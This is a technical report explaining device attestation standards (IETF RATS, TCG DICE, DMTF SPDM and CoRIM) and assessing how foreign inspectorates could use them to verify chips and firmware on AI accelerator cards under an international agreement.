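# Device attestation standards: IETF RATS, TCG DICE and DMTF SPDM, and their use by international verifiers

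## What device attestation is and which bodies standardise it

Device attestation is how a computing device proves to an outsider which hardware it is and which firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip) it runs. The device collects data about its own state and signs the data with a key that only it holds. A remote party then checks the signature and compares the data with what it expected. *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024), a guide from the industry body Trusted Computing Group (TCG), defines the result as "difficult-to-forge cryptographic evidence" about a device's software.

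Most current uses are commercial. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) lists use cases that include a network operator that admits only machines in good condition and a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model only to devices that have passed a check. The list, which is explicitly incomplete, does not include an inspector from a foreign government.

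Suppose a state has signed an agreement on AI that lets AI accelerator cards run only firmware from an approved list. An accelerator card is a circuit board whose main chip does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. A foreign inspectorate wants to know which chip is on a card in one of the state's data centres and which firmware the card is running. It cannot rely on what the data centre's operator says, because the operator is the party under inspection. Reading a version number off the card is hardly better, because a programmer can make firmware report any version number.

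The inspectorate needs the two answers together. The Trusted Computing Group points out that the proof has little value if a compromised device can take on the identity and evidence of a clean one. The operator in this example could try this by keeping one unmodified card and using its responses in place of those from a tampered card.

### The cryptographic parts

A *hash* is a short number of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file produces a very different hash, and for the formulas in current use, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An inspectorate that knows the hash of an approved firmware can therefore recognise that firmware, but it cannot determine what unfamiliar code does from its hash.

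A *digital signature* depends on a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since, but this doesn't show that the message is true.

A public key is a long number that doesn't identify its owner, so somebody has to vouch for whose it is. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular device or company. Certificates can be linked in a *certificate chain*. For example, a factory key might sign the chip's certificate, and the chipmaker's top-level key might sign the factory key's certificate. The checker follows the signatures from the chip's certificate up to the top-level key.

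At the top there is no further signature to check, so the checker must already hold a public key it has decided to trust, called its *trust anchor*. Birkholz and colleagues adopt an older IETF definition in which the key comes with data limiting what its owner may vouch for. The inspectorate could thus accept a chipmaker's key only for statements about that maker's chips. It would also want to obtain the key by a route the operator does not control.

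A *measurement* is a recorded fact about code or configuration, usually a hash. When the card starts, each piece of code hashes the next before handing control to it. The hashing happens first because malicious code could falsify its own record if it ran before it was measured.

The first piece is the *root of trust*. Nothing beneath it can measure or check it, so everyone has to assume it behaves correctly. Designers protect it with hardware, for instance by placing the first code in read-only memory. If it fails, all the evidence built on it is suspect.

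The root of trust is inside the card, while the trust anchor, which is easily confused with it, is in the inspectorate's own records. Both often depend on the same company, because the firm that designed the chip also signs its certificates. A bank that has bought the card presumably trusts that company already, but a foreign inspectorate may not, and signatures lower down the chain can't make up for that lack of trust.

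To check the card, the inspectorate sends it a *nonce*, a fresh unpredictable number, so that a recording of an old answer won't pass. The card signs its measurements together with the nonce and returns them with its certificate chain. The inspectorate follows the chain up to its trust anchor, checks the signature and the nonce, and confirms that the measurements are on its list of approved values. In the standards' terms, the card is the Attester, the signed data is Evidence, and the inspectorate acts as Verifier.

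The result of an attestation must then have consequences. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs attestations where nobody reads them. A cloud company can withhold data or network access from a machine that fails attestation. An inspectorate abroad cannot, so the agreement would have to set the consequences.

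Other components in the card's server, such as disk controllers, graphics accelerators and the small management computer on the main board, often come from different suppliers. The Trusted Computing Group describes each of them as also having its own root of trust and its own arrangements for checking it. An inspectorate that wanted to vouch for the whole server would have to run a version of the check on every component. If each supplier used a private format, the inspectorate would need separate tools and expertise for each.

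### The three bodies

Three organisations have each taken on a part of this problem.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's basic protocols, including TLS, which secures web connections. It has no corporate members. People take part as individuals, mostly on open mailing lists, though employers often pay for their time. Its working group on remote attestation procedures (RATS) defines who sends what to whom during attestation, and in what format. According to the group's charter, printed in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, several industries already have their own attestation mechanisms, but there is "no interoperable way to create and process attestation evidence" across manufacturers. The charter describes the problem the group set out to solve, so it doesn't show how much of that problem remains. The RATS architecture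 has five authors, who worked for Fraunhofer SIT in Germany, Microsoft, Sandelman Software Works, Intel and Huawei.

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) is a not-for-profit consortium that began in 2003 with 14 companies and now has more than 75 in its work groups. Its role in attestation is to standardise device identity. Its best-known product is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and reports measurements. Most business laptops and servers now contain one. For smaller devices and components inside larger ones, TCG designed the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which gives a chip an identity that depends on its code. Members write the specifications and adopt them by supermajority vote, and anyone may download them for free.

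Chipmakers have a strong position in TCG. Its president, Joe Pennisi, is a security architect at NVIDIA, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Session #1*, and Arm joined its board in May 2025. Chinese firms also take part. Huawei joined the board in May 2016, when Lenovo already had a seat (Trusted Computing Group, 2016). A Huawei engineer contributed to the 2024 overview, and TCG has a work group for Greater China. The Trusted Computing Group's *Industry Participation* (2015) offered government agencies a place in the work groups without a fee or a vote, so an inspectorate could have followed the drafting from inside.

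DMTF, the third body, describes itself in its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) as a not-for-profit association of industry members that promotes systems management and interoperability. Much of its work concerns routine server management, such as remotely reading temperatures or updating firmware. For attestation, it standardises SPDM, a protocol that lets one component in a machine request another's certificates and measurements.

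Chinese membership is easiest to document at DMTF, which publishes its member list. Lenovo is one of eight companies on the board, with Broadcom, Cisco, Dell, HPE, Intel, Verizon and the Brazilian firm Positivo. The next tier includes Alibaba, Huawei, H3C, IEIT Systems and xFusion, alongside AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The processor designer Loongson and the chip company Montage Technology belong to a third tier, and two Chinese standards organisations are alliance partners. *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2023), an academic study from outside DMTF, also names Alibaba, Huawei and Lenovo among the major companies behind the organisation.

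Chinese and American companies can both work on the text of SPDM, and neither government would have to ask the other for access to it. That makes SPDM a better starting point for an inspectorate than a format belonging to one vendor. But DMTF's member list doesn't show that any Chinese accelerator implements the protocol, let alone that either government would trust an attestation from the other country's chips.

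The three bodies are linked by shared contributors and joint work. Ned Smith of Intel co-wrote the RATS architecture, co-chairs the RATS working group and contributed to TCG's overview. TCG and DMTF have had a formal cooperation agreement since at least 2022, when the DMTF (2022) board approved the current text, and in September 2026 they announced a joint effort on device authentication. DMTF (2025) also made a joint announcement with TCG and four other industry groups that SPDM supports post-quantum cryptography, meaning signature and key-exchange methods that should withstand quantum computers. This matters to international verifiers because an agreement between states could easily outlast today's signature algorithms.

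New attestation standards are still appearing. Kovacs (2026), in *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*, reports on one from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and two partners. TRACE covers evidence about AI agents while they run, a layer above the card and its firmware.

The main documents stand at quite different stages.

| Document | Body | What it covers | Date and status |
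|---|---|---|---|
| RATS Architecture (RFC 9334) | IETF | Roles and messages | January 2023; informational, outside the standards track |
| Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) | IETF | Format for manufacturers' statements and approved values | Working-group draft; version 10 in March 2026 |
| DICE Attestation Architecture | TCG | Evidence from chips with DICE | First edition 2021; version 1.2 in 2025 |
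| Component RIM Binding for CoRIM | TCG | TCG's additional requirements for CoRIM files | Specification; last update August 2026 |
| SPDM | DMTF | Exchange between components | Version 1.0 in December 2019; version 1.4 in May 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 25706 | ISO and IEC | International edition of SPDM | February 2026; contains SPDM 1.3.1 |
| TPM 2.0 Library | TCG | The older security chip | 2014; ISO/IEC standard since 2015; version 185 in 2026 |

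The last column matters to anyone drafting an agreement. A treaty annex can cite an ISO standard fairly safely, but citing a draft is riskier because the working group may still change it. Published documents also change. The history of DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* lists eighteen releases in six years, and corrections to versions 1.2 and 1.3 came out after 1.4, so two cards from the same year may well implement different versions.

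### Three levels of interoperability

"Interoperable" can mean several things. Whether inspectors from two states could share one piece of evidence, such as a signed message from the accelerator card, depends on which meaning applies.

The lowest level is *syntactic interoperability*, which means that both inspectorates' software can parse the message into its fields, extract the measurements and verify the signature. A public specification and a few test files provide most of what this requires.

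*Semantic interoperability* requires both inspectorates to give the fields the same meaning. If the message contains a hash labelled "firmware", one inspectorate may take it to cover all the code on the card, while the other takes it to cover only the first program to start, with the configuration settings in another field. Both would have parsed the message correctly but would believe different things about the card. Birkholz and colleagues call a common terminology "vital for semantic interoperability" across vendors, and they spend much of their document trying to supply one. However, shared terms for the roles don't specify what a particular maker's fifth measurement refers to.

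*Appraisal interoperability* means that both inspectorates reach the same verdict. They can agree on every field and still reach different verdicts. For example, the card might run a firmware version with a known flaw, which one side tolerates until the next maintenance date and the other treats as a failure, or one side might have last month's list of approved hashes. The IETF charter puts formats for appraisal policy, the rules by which a verifier judges evidence, outside the RATS group's scope. This is sensible for companies, since a bank and a cloud provider have no reason to want the same rules, but parties to an agreement do have a reason, and they would have to write the rules themselves.

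They would also have to decide how much assurance an approved hash gives. The Trusted Computing Group argues in an article that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit of the code, and that an unexplained hash offers no real assurance where a state might compel a cloud provider to install a compromised build. The inspectorate would be in a similar position. False failures can also do harm. The same article notes that one bad attestation signal in a commercial data centre can lead to hardware worth millions being wrongly condemned. Between states, a false failure could look like a breach of the agreement, particularly if the other side's inspectors had passed the same card.

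The rest of this report assesses every standard and product at these three levels. A format that does well on parsing may do badly on meaning, and doing well on both does not settle the verdict.

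## RATS: the roles, the messages and who must trust whom

The IETF published the RATS architecture (Birkholz and colleagues) as RFC 9334 in January 2023. It provides a vocabulary of roles and the messages that pass between them, and explains which roles must trust which. It does not define a protocol or message format.

The RATS architecture distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a quality of a device, from trust, which is a choice somebody makes about it. Two governments could agree on how well an accelerator card protects its keys and still make different choices about whether to rely on it.

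### The roles and what passes between them

Birkholz and colleagues define each role by what it consumes and produces. The last column of the table applies the roles to the accelerator card and the foreign inspectorate.

| Role | Consumes | Produces | Holder in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | – | Evidence | The card |
| Endorser | – | Endorsements | Usually the chipmaker |
| Reference Value Provider | – | Reference values | Usually the chipmaker |
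| Verifier Owner | – | Appraisal policy for Evidence | Whoever configures the Verifier |
| Verifier | Evidence, Endorsements, reference values, appraisal policy for Evidence | Attestation results | The inspectorate, the manufacturer or another body |
| Relying Party Owner | – | Appraisal policy for attestation results | The inspectorate's management |
| Relying Party | Attestation results and the policy for them | A decision | The inspectorate |

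An Endorsement is a statement that the card has certain capabilities, such as keeping its signing key secret, while a reference value is what the Verifier compares a measurement with.

A role is a job, and one organisation can hold several. An inspectorate that checks the card entirely by itself is the Verifier, the Relying Party, the Verifier Owner and the Relying Party Owner. Several organisations can also share one role.

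The Verifier and the Relying Party each make an appraisal because each applies a different policy. The Verifier appraises the Evidence, for example by checking that the firmware's hash belongs to an approved set. It then issues an Attestation Result, which may be a simple yes or no or a longer list of claims. The Relying Party appraises that result by its own rules, for example that it must be less than a day old, so it doesn't need to understand firmware hashes. A pass from the Verifier means only that the Evidence satisfied the Verifier Owner's policy, and doesn't establish whether the card complies with the agreement.

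### Inside the Attester

Firmware that measured itself could report whatever its author liked, so an Attester has at least two parts. The *target environment* is the part being examined, such as the card's main firmware. The *attesting environment*, which on the card could be a small security processor, reads the target's memory and settings, turns them into claims and signs them. The target must not be able to reach the signing key or change the claims, because compromised firmware could then forge a clean record.

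A TPM stores and signs measurements but does not collect them, so another component has to supply them. Birkholz and colleagues count the two together as the attesting environment. An inspectorate that relies on the measurements therefore has to trust both.

In a *layered Attester*, a target becomes an attesting environment itself. In the RFC's example, a device's start-up code in read-only memory starts a bootloader, which starts the operating system kernel. The read-only code measures the bootloader and signs the claim, then the bootloader measures the kernel and signs that claim. The Verifier receives both claims and has to check the one about the bootloader first, because a tampered bootloader could sign a false measurement of the kernel. The read-only code is the root of trust, so claims about it come from an Endorser.

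A server with eight accelerator cards is a *composite device*, and each card is an Attester. If only the server's management controller can reach the outside network, the controller acts as *lead Attester*. It collects the cards' Evidence, adds its own Evidence about the machine's layout and sends everything to the Verifier.

How much a dishonest lead Attester could falsify depends on who signs the Evidence. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), a draft for public review, describes several patterns. If each card signs its own Evidence, the lead can withhold that Evidence but cannot alter it unnoticed. If the cards cannot sign, they send their claims to the lead over a protected internal path and the lead signs for them. The inspectorate then has to trust the lead as well. In another pattern, which seems better suited to inspections, every card is a full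 Attester and a host computer that nobody needs to trust forwards the Evidence.

None of these patterns reveals a card that does not respond. The Trusted Computing Group notes that when a controller lists the devices attached to it, a component that fails to respond stays hidden. Attestation can show that the cards that responded run approved firmware, but an inspectorate would need another method, such as walking through the building and counting cards, to establish that there are no others.

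### The passport model and the background-check model

Birkholz and colleagues describe two main routes for the messages. Suppose a laboratory appointed by the parties to the agreement runs the Verifier, and the inspectorate is the Relying Party.

The *passport model* takes its name from the way a citizen obtains a passport from one authority and shows it to another:

1. The card sends its Evidence to the laboratory.
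2. The laboratory appraises the Evidence and returns a signed attestation result to the card.
3. The card stores the result without interpreting it, and presents it to the inspectorate.
4. The inspectorate checks the laboratory's signature and applies its own policy to the result.

The laboratory sees the card's firmware versions and configuration, while the inspectorate sees only what the laboratory put in the result. The card can present the same result to a second state's inspectorate without the laboratory learning of it.

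In the *background-check model*, the inspectorate makes the enquiry, as an employer does about an applicant:

1. The card sends its Evidence to the inspectorate.
2. The inspectorate forwards the Evidence to the laboratory without parsing it.
3. The laboratory appraises the Evidence and returns its result to the inspectorate.
4. The inspectorate applies its own policy to the result.

Here the Evidence passes through the inspectorate, which can read it unless the card encrypted it for the laboratory. The laboratory learns which inspectorate is asking about which card. The operator does not see the result unless somebody passes it on.

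Birkholz and colleagues warn that anyone who learns that a device runs weak firmware can target it more effectively. An inspected state might therefore prefer the passport model, with a laboratory it had helped to choose as the Verifier. An inspectorate has reason to prefer the background-check model, because it could keep a copy of the Evidence and submit it to another Verifier if it doubted the first one's result.

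The passport model also lets the operator withhold a bad result. In commerce the operator gains nothing by this, because a Relying Party assumes by default that a device is non-compliant and refuses access until it sees a good result. An inspectorate grants no access that it could refuse, so the agreement would have to count a missing result as a failure. It would also have to allow for innocent causes, such as an unreachable Verifier.

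### When did the card collect the claim?

Genuine Evidence may still be useless if it is about last year's firmware. Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to establish that Evidence is recent enough, but each leaves something unproved.

The card signs a timestamp along with its claims, and the Verifier compares it with its own clock. The permitted difference must allow for slight disagreement between the two clocks. The card can also attach a timestamp to each claim to show when it collected that claim. Both uses require a clock the operator cannot set. Many protected environments inside chips have no such clock and could only read one outside their protection.

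A card needs no clock to sign the Verifier's nonce, and doing so proves that it signed after the Verifier generated the nonce. The signature does not prove that the card measured anything after that moment, because the firmware hash may date from the last time the card started.

The RFC's timing examples make the gap precise. Let *N* be the time at which the Verifier sends the nonce and *R* the time at which it appraises the answer. Let *V* be the time at which the card recorded the measurement and *E* the time at which it signed. The age of the measurement at appraisal is

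*R* − *V* = (*R* − *E*) + (*E* − *V*).

The Verifier cannot observe *E*, but it knows that signing came after the nonce, so *R* − *E* is at most *R* − *N*. Therefore

age ≤ (*R* − *N*) + (*E* − *V*).

The Verifier times the first bracket itself, but only the card can report the second. If the answer arrives two seconds after the Verifier sends the nonce, and the card reports that it took the measurement 40 days before signing, the measurement is at most 40 days and two seconds old. The nonce establishes the two-second limit, but the inspectorate has to rely on the card's report for the 40 days.

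*Epoch identifiers* come from a separate service, the epoch ID distributor, which periodically sends everyone a new one. The card includes the latest identifier in its Evidence, and the Verifier accepts it if it is among the most recent that the Verifier has received. This shows that the card signed after the distributor issued the identifier, so the Evidence dates from roughly the current period. As with a nonce, the measurement itself may be older. An attacker who delays identifiers on their way to the Verifier can get old Evidence accepted as fresh, and Birkholz and colleagues concede that detecting lost or reordered messages does not stop this.

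When several inspectorates check the same device, epoch identifiers have an advantage over nonces. A nonce shows that Evidence is fresh only to the party that generated it. A second state that receives the same Evidence later cannot tell whether the first state had agreed the number with the operator beforehand. With a shared epoch identifier, both states can check the same signed message, provided both trust the distributor. The IETF working group has a draft format for such identifiers, *Epoch Markers*, which was at version 3 in March 2026. States that prefer nonces could each supply one for the card to sign.

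A nonce protects against replay only if the Verifier checks it. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, sent signed measurements from an emulated TPM to Veraison, an open-source Verifier. When Sokolov replayed an old message in a new session, Veraison still returned its best verdict, "affirming". The module for that type of Evidence checked the signature and the measurements but never compared the nonce. The output still included a nonce, which hid the omission. After a one-line change and an added policy rule, the same message passed in its own session and failed on replay. Sokolov read the source code and found the same gap in Veraison's other TPM module, but the modules for three other kinds of platform did check the nonce. The emulated TPM hardly affects the result, since the fault was in the Verifier. An inspectorate would have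 to test its Verifier with replayed messages, whatever format the cards used.

### Who must trust whom

The IETF charter calls the Verifier a "trusted third party" with trusted links to the supply chain. In practice, a Relying Party expresses its trust by storing the Verifier's public key, or the key of an authority that certifies the Verifier, among its trust anchors. The Verifier stores the keys of the Endorsers it accepts.

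This arrangement saves the Relying Party a great deal of work, because it needs to trust only the Verifier instead of evaluating every manufacturer. But an inspectorate that accepts a Verifier accepts its list of trustworthy manufacturers, its reference values, its policy for judging Evidence and how carefully it checks freshness. The inspectorate also assumes that nobody has broken into the Verifier since the two exchanged keys.

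Birkholz and colleagues suggest a stronger arrangement in which the Verifier first acts as an Attester and proves to the Relying Party which software it runs. This would help against malware, but not much against a Verifier whose owner had deliberately configured a lenient policy, unless the Verifier's own Evidence also covered the policy.

Segat (2026), in *Federating Trust Perimeters*, criticises this part of the architecture. Trust in a Verifier is always bilateral, and the parties have to set it up in advance. Segat argues that the architecture lacks a way for many mutually distrusting parties to agree on which Verifiers are acceptable, and proposes a shared ledger for companies whose software has to cooperate without prior arrangement. States would face only part of that problem, because there are far fewer of them and they could name acceptable Verifiers in the agreement. They would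 still need a procedure for removing any Verifier that lost a party's confidence.

The Attester's side must also trust the Verifier, because Evidence can contain sensitive details. Before sending Evidence, the Attester's side may require the Verifier to identify itself or even attest. An inspected state could use this to make sure that Evidence went only to the agreed body.

Two options in the RFC would suit an agreement badly. The first lets a Verifier share a secret key with the device instead of using a public key. Anyone who can check a message with a shared key can also forge one, so an inspectorate could not use such Evidence to convince a third state. The second lets the device send unsigned Evidence over a protected channel, although Birkholz and colleagues say that this always creates significant risk. Only the party at the other end of the channel would know that the Evidence was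 genuine. If inspectorates are to check one another's work, the agreement would have to require public-key signatures.

### Physical possession

Someone with physical access to a device can attack it in ways a remote hacker cannot. Birkholz and colleagues mention opening the chip's package, disturbing its power supply or clock to induce errors, and deducing secrets from its power consumption. If any of these attacks yields the signing key, the attacker can forge Evidence that passes every check. Birkholz and colleagues therefore note that a company may trust devices on its own premises but not identical devices that belong to others.

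A Verifier can narrow its trust by storing the keys of specific devices, after checking with the Endorser or carrying out a security analysis of the device, rather than accepting every device that a manufacturer endorses. An owner with many devices can run its own Endorser, which vouches only for those devices.

An inspectorate is in the opposite position from that company, because all the cards it wants to check are on the inspected party's premises. It could still use the same remedy by recording each card's public key at installation, so that the operator could not later substitute another genuine card from elsewhere. Recording keys does not protect the cards afterwards. The RFC's examples of owners who must not be able to extract keys are people with mobile phones and login devices. A state could spend several years in a well-equipped laboratory extracting one key, so the agreement would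 also need tamper-resistant chips, seals or visits.

### The inspectorate or the manufacturer as Verifier

The same card and the same messages give an inspectorate quite different assurance depending on who runs the Verifier.

| | Inspectorate runs the Verifier | Manufacturer runs the Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the Evidence | The inspectorate | The manufacturer, and possibly the inspectorate if it forwards the message |
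| Who writes the policy for Evidence | The inspectorate | The manufacturer |
| What the inspectorate has to obtain | Endorsements, reference values and a description of the Evidence format | The Verifier's public key and a description of the result format |
| What a dishonest manufacturer could do | Endorse a fake card, or approve firmware with a hidden function | The same, and also issue a false result for one particular card |
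| What happens if the service closes | The inspectorate can continue until its reference values are out of date | No new results |

The inspectorate depends on the manufacturer in both cases, because the manufacturer designed the root of trust and vouches for it. Running the Verifier itself lets the inspectorate limit how the manufacturer could cheat, because reference values are files that it can keep and compare with those that other states received. An online service could give a false verdict about a single card on a single day, which would leave much less to examine. The manufacturer's home government might also compel it to cheat.

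Running the Verifier takes more expertise, and it requires reference values that the inspectorate may not be able to get. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a draft adopted by the RATS working group, observes that suppliers may not want to reveal these values to a single central Verifier. It reports that component manufacturers currently run some Verifiers, system integrators run others, and some are under local control close to the device, and that one kind rarely does the whole job. The draft describes a *lead Verifier* that splits up a server's Evidence, sends each part to a specialised Verifier and combines the results. An inspectorate could be the lead and let each supplier appraise its own components. But the lead has to trust every specialised Verifier fully, so the inspectorate would again be accepting each manufacturer's word about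 its own components.

*TrustMee* (2026), a system for attesting protected environments in processors, has the manufacturer write and sign the code that checks its devices' Evidence. The device sends this code, or a reference to it, along with the Evidence. The Verifier's operator runs the code in isolation, applies its own policy and signs a result that identifies the code. The code contains the manufacturer's knowledge of its own format. The inspectorate could examine and approve the code in advance, but would still have to find any dishonest line in it.

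### Results before Evidence

Birkholz and colleagues argue that standardisation matters more for attestation results than for Evidence. Their argument is based on the passport model, where only the card and its Verifier exchange Evidence, so they can use any format they share. The result goes on to many kinds of Relying Party, and each has to read it within a protocol it already uses. In the background-check model, a Relying Party does handle Evidence, but it only forwards the Evidence and needs no software to parse it.

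A Verifier can also translate manufacturer-specific measurements into a result expressed in terms that apply to any manufacturer's device. A bank that deals with devices from twenty manufacturers then needs to read only one format and trust only one signer.

The reasoning assumes that the Relying Party has a Verifier that it accepts and that can read the Evidence. An inspectorate that distrusts the manufacturer would not accept the manufacturer's Verifier. A standard format for results would not help, because a false result can also follow the format. The inspectorate would have to read the Evidence itself or find another body that can, and then the format of Evidence matters a great deal. If five inspectorates each wrote their own software for the proprietary formats of four chipmakers, they would have twenty programs to maintain, compared with five if the chipmakers used one common format.

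That overstates the need somewhat. The four chipmakers could each publish a full description of their own format, and the inspectorates could share open-source software for reading all four, once each inspectorate had reviewed the code. So the distrustful inspectorate needs Evidence in an *open* format, with every field explained. A *common* format would mainly save it work. Standard results would still let inspectorates compare verdicts without exchanging the raw Evidence that the inspected state wants to protect.

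Even with an open Evidence format, a verifier can't be sure of the hardware, because a chip with a backdoor could produce perfectly formed Evidence. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a verifier that does not trust a chip's design has to check that the manufactured chip matches the design and that the design contains no backdoor.

RFC 9334 is only informational and leaves all the formats to other documents. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that the RFC also names no reference implementation. It provides no syntactic interoperability, so two products can both follow it and be unable to parse a single message from each other. It helps with semantic interoperability by fixing the names of the roles and messages, and it leaves appraisal to whoever owns the policies. A treaty could usefully borrow its definitions, but a clause that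 required only "attestation in accordance with RFC 9334" would require very little of a chipmaker.

### How the Trusted Computing Group uses the vocabulary

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) has adopted most of this vocabulary. Its *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025), a published specification, has the same roles and the same two models, and cites the RATS architecture for many of its definitions. This is partly because two of the three chairs of the TCG group that wrote it, Henk Birkholz and Ned Smith, also co-wrote the RFC. The framework's listed contributors came from eight organisations, including AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. None was a company from mainland China, whereas the RFC had a co-author from Huawei.

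Part 1 adds a term, *Actor*, for the machine or service that carries out a role. Two attestation systems that assign roles to Actors differently can still work together if they share data formats. Part 1 also adds two models for continuing supervision. In the *periodic recheck* model, a timer or an event triggers a new attestation. In the *subscription* model, parties publish messages as circumstances change, so a card entering a debugging mode could send new Evidence at once. Either model would suit an agreement better than a single check at installation, if the operator could not block the messages without being detected.

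The Trusted Computing Group calls Evidence *fresh* if it still describes the device's actual state when the Verifier appraises it, and *recent* if little time has passed since the device collected it. If the device's firmware is updated one second after the measurement, the Evidence is still recent but no longer fresh. A Verifier often cannot be certain that Evidence is fresh, so it uses recentness as an approximation.

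The largest addition is *implicit attestation*. The device holds a key that it can use only while it is in an approved state, so using the key successfully counts as passing the check, and no outside Verifier examines any measurements. Part 1 requires an Endorsement for this, as for every root of trust, because otherwise nobody could know that the key depended on the firmware. Implicit attestation is efficient for a company that trusts the manufacturer, but an inspectorate would learn only that the card satisfied a condition somebody else had built in. It could not see the measurement or apply its own policy.

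Part 2, dated 31 March 2026, is closer to what states need. In its section on consistency, the Trusted Computing Group considers two Verifiers that receive the same Evidence and should reach equivalent results. If all other inputs are the same and neither Verifier made an error, any difference in results must come from different policies. The draft proposes fixing the inputs for each period, so that every Verifier uses the Evidence, Endorsements and reference values available at the same moment. It also suggests keeping an audit trail that outsiders can inspect.

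Two inspectorates could adopt this procedure directly. If they disagreed about a card, they would first confirm that they had used the same message and the same dated list of approved hashes, and could then look for the policy rule they differed on. TCG still marks the draft as work in progress and advises readers not to design products from it. The draft also does not choose the policy, so the procedure could show two states where they disagree but could not resolve the disagreement.

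## Endorsements and reference values: what the manufacturer says and what is acceptable

Two inspectorates can give their Verifiers the same inputs only if they agree on what each input means. Endorsements and reference values are easy to confuse because the chipmaker usually supplies both. *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) defines endorsements as statements about the state a device is in and reference values as statements about the states it is allowed to be in.

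Evidence and Endorsements both describe the *actual state* of one device at one time, so each claim has a single value, such as the hash of the firmware the device is running. Evidence comes from the device itself, while Endorsements come from an Endorser, such as the chipmaker or a certification body, and usually describe things the device cannot credibly report about itself.

Reference values describe a *reference state*, in which one claim can have many values, such as the hashes of all forty approved firmware releases. A list of those hashes doesn't show which release a particular card is running. Reference values can also be forbidden values or the two ends of a permitted range. The appraisal policy determines how the Verifier compares the actual state with the reference state.

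The document is informational, like the RATS architecture (RFC 9334), which it updates. Where the two differ on Endorsements and reference values, the newer text takes precedence. The IETF's steering group has approved version 13, dated 14 October 2026, but as of late November the IETF had not announced the approval or published the text as an RFC. An agreement drafted before publication should allow the document to be added later, because citing RFC 9334 alone would omit these refinements.

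### One card and four verdicts

Suppose the chipmaker has issued an Endorsement, in this case a certificate for the card's signing key. The card's Evidence contains firmware hash H, which is on the chipmaker's list of reference values. Under the inspectorate's policy, a card is acceptable if a chipmaker the inspectorate recognises has certified the key and the firmware is on the current list. All the Verifier's checks succeed, so it passes the card.

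The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | What the Verifier finds | Verdict | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A genuine card with approved firmware | Pass | – |
| No certificate links the key to a trust anchor | An unknown signer | Reject the Evidence unread | A counterfeit, or a chipmaker whose key the inspectorate has not stored |
| The card reports hash X, which is not on the list | A genuine card with unknown firmware | Fail | Tampering, or a release newer than the list |
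| The chipmaker discovers a flaw in H and removes it from the list | A genuine card with withdrawn firmware | Fail, but still a pass for a Verifier with the old list | The operator has not updated the card yet |

The card does not pass if its key is unknown or its hash is unlisted, but an inspectorate should report the two cases differently. If the key is unknown, the inspectorate has learned nothing about the firmware. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (CoRIM; Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft IETF file format for Endorsements and reference values, forbids a Verifier to process Evidence that it cannot validate. If the hash is unlisted, the inspectorate knows that a genuine card signed the report and which hash it reported, so it can ask the operator and the chipmaker what the firmware is.

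In the last row, nothing about the card has changed, only the list.

Thaler and colleagues treat the Verifier's stored trust anchors as another kind of reference state, namely the acceptable values for the key at the top of the chain. Anyone who can alter either the stored anchors or the list of hashes can change a verdict, so the inspectorate has to protect both.

### Endorsements that depend on a condition

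Some claims about a device are true only under certain conditions. For example, a security certification might apply only to devices with serial numbers in a given range and a particular firmware configuration. The certifier can issue a *conditional endorsement*, which pairs a condition with a set of claims. If the condition holds, the Verifier adds the claims to its record of the device's actual state.

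A claim added in this way may satisfy the condition of another Endorsement, so the Verifier has to repeat the matching. Take two invented Endorsements, in the order in which the Verifier reads them:

1. Any card of this model with security version 7 or higher has certification C.
2. Firmware with hash H has security version 7.

A security version is a number that the maker normally raises when it fixes a security flaw. The card reports only its model and H. On the first pass, the Verifier finds no security version, so it skips the first Endorsement. The second Endorsement applies and adds version 7. On the second pass, the first Endorsement applies and adds certification C. The third pass adds nothing, so the Verifier stops.

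With *n* conditional endorsements, the Verifier needs at most *n* + 1 passes, because at least one more endorsement must apply on every pass except the last. The order of the endorsements does not affect the final claims if the conditions only require claims to be present, because no pass removes a claim. But a Verifier that made only one pass would miss certification C. If the agreement required that certification, two inspectorates with identical files could disagree about the card because one programmer had left out the repeated passes. The CoRIM draft also lets a Verifier sort the statements first so that each comes after the ones it depends on.

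In a conditional endorsement, the Endorser decides what counts as matching the condition, even though the Verifier's owner decides everything else about appraisal. Thaler and colleagues reason that the condition determines only whether the endorsement applies to the device, not whether the device is trustworthy. They concede that this complicates Verifiers, which may need to understand several sets of matching rules, and they allow a very small Verifier to leave out support for conditional endorsements. An agreement that relied on these endorsements would therefore have to require Verifiers to support them.

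### When genuine statements conflict

Each supplier of a server's parts can endorse its own part. Trusting a supplier's signature is not enough, because an operating-system vendor may be a good authority on its software but a poor one on the processor. Thaler and colleagues therefore require the Verifier's policy to specify which Endorser may vouch for which part. The Evidence may help the Verifier find the right Endorsement, but it cannot confer this authority, because the device would then be choosing who may vouch for it.

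Even a single authorised Endorser can contradict itself. Suppose a chipmaker signs a statement in March that any card with firmware hash H is trustworthy. In June it learns of a flaw and signs another statement that any card with H is untrustworthy. Both signatures are genuine and the chipmaker's key is still valid, so a verifier can't tell from the signatures which statement applies. Thaler and colleagues conclude that a format for Endorsements needs a validity period for the content as well as for the signer's key, and CoRIM has both.

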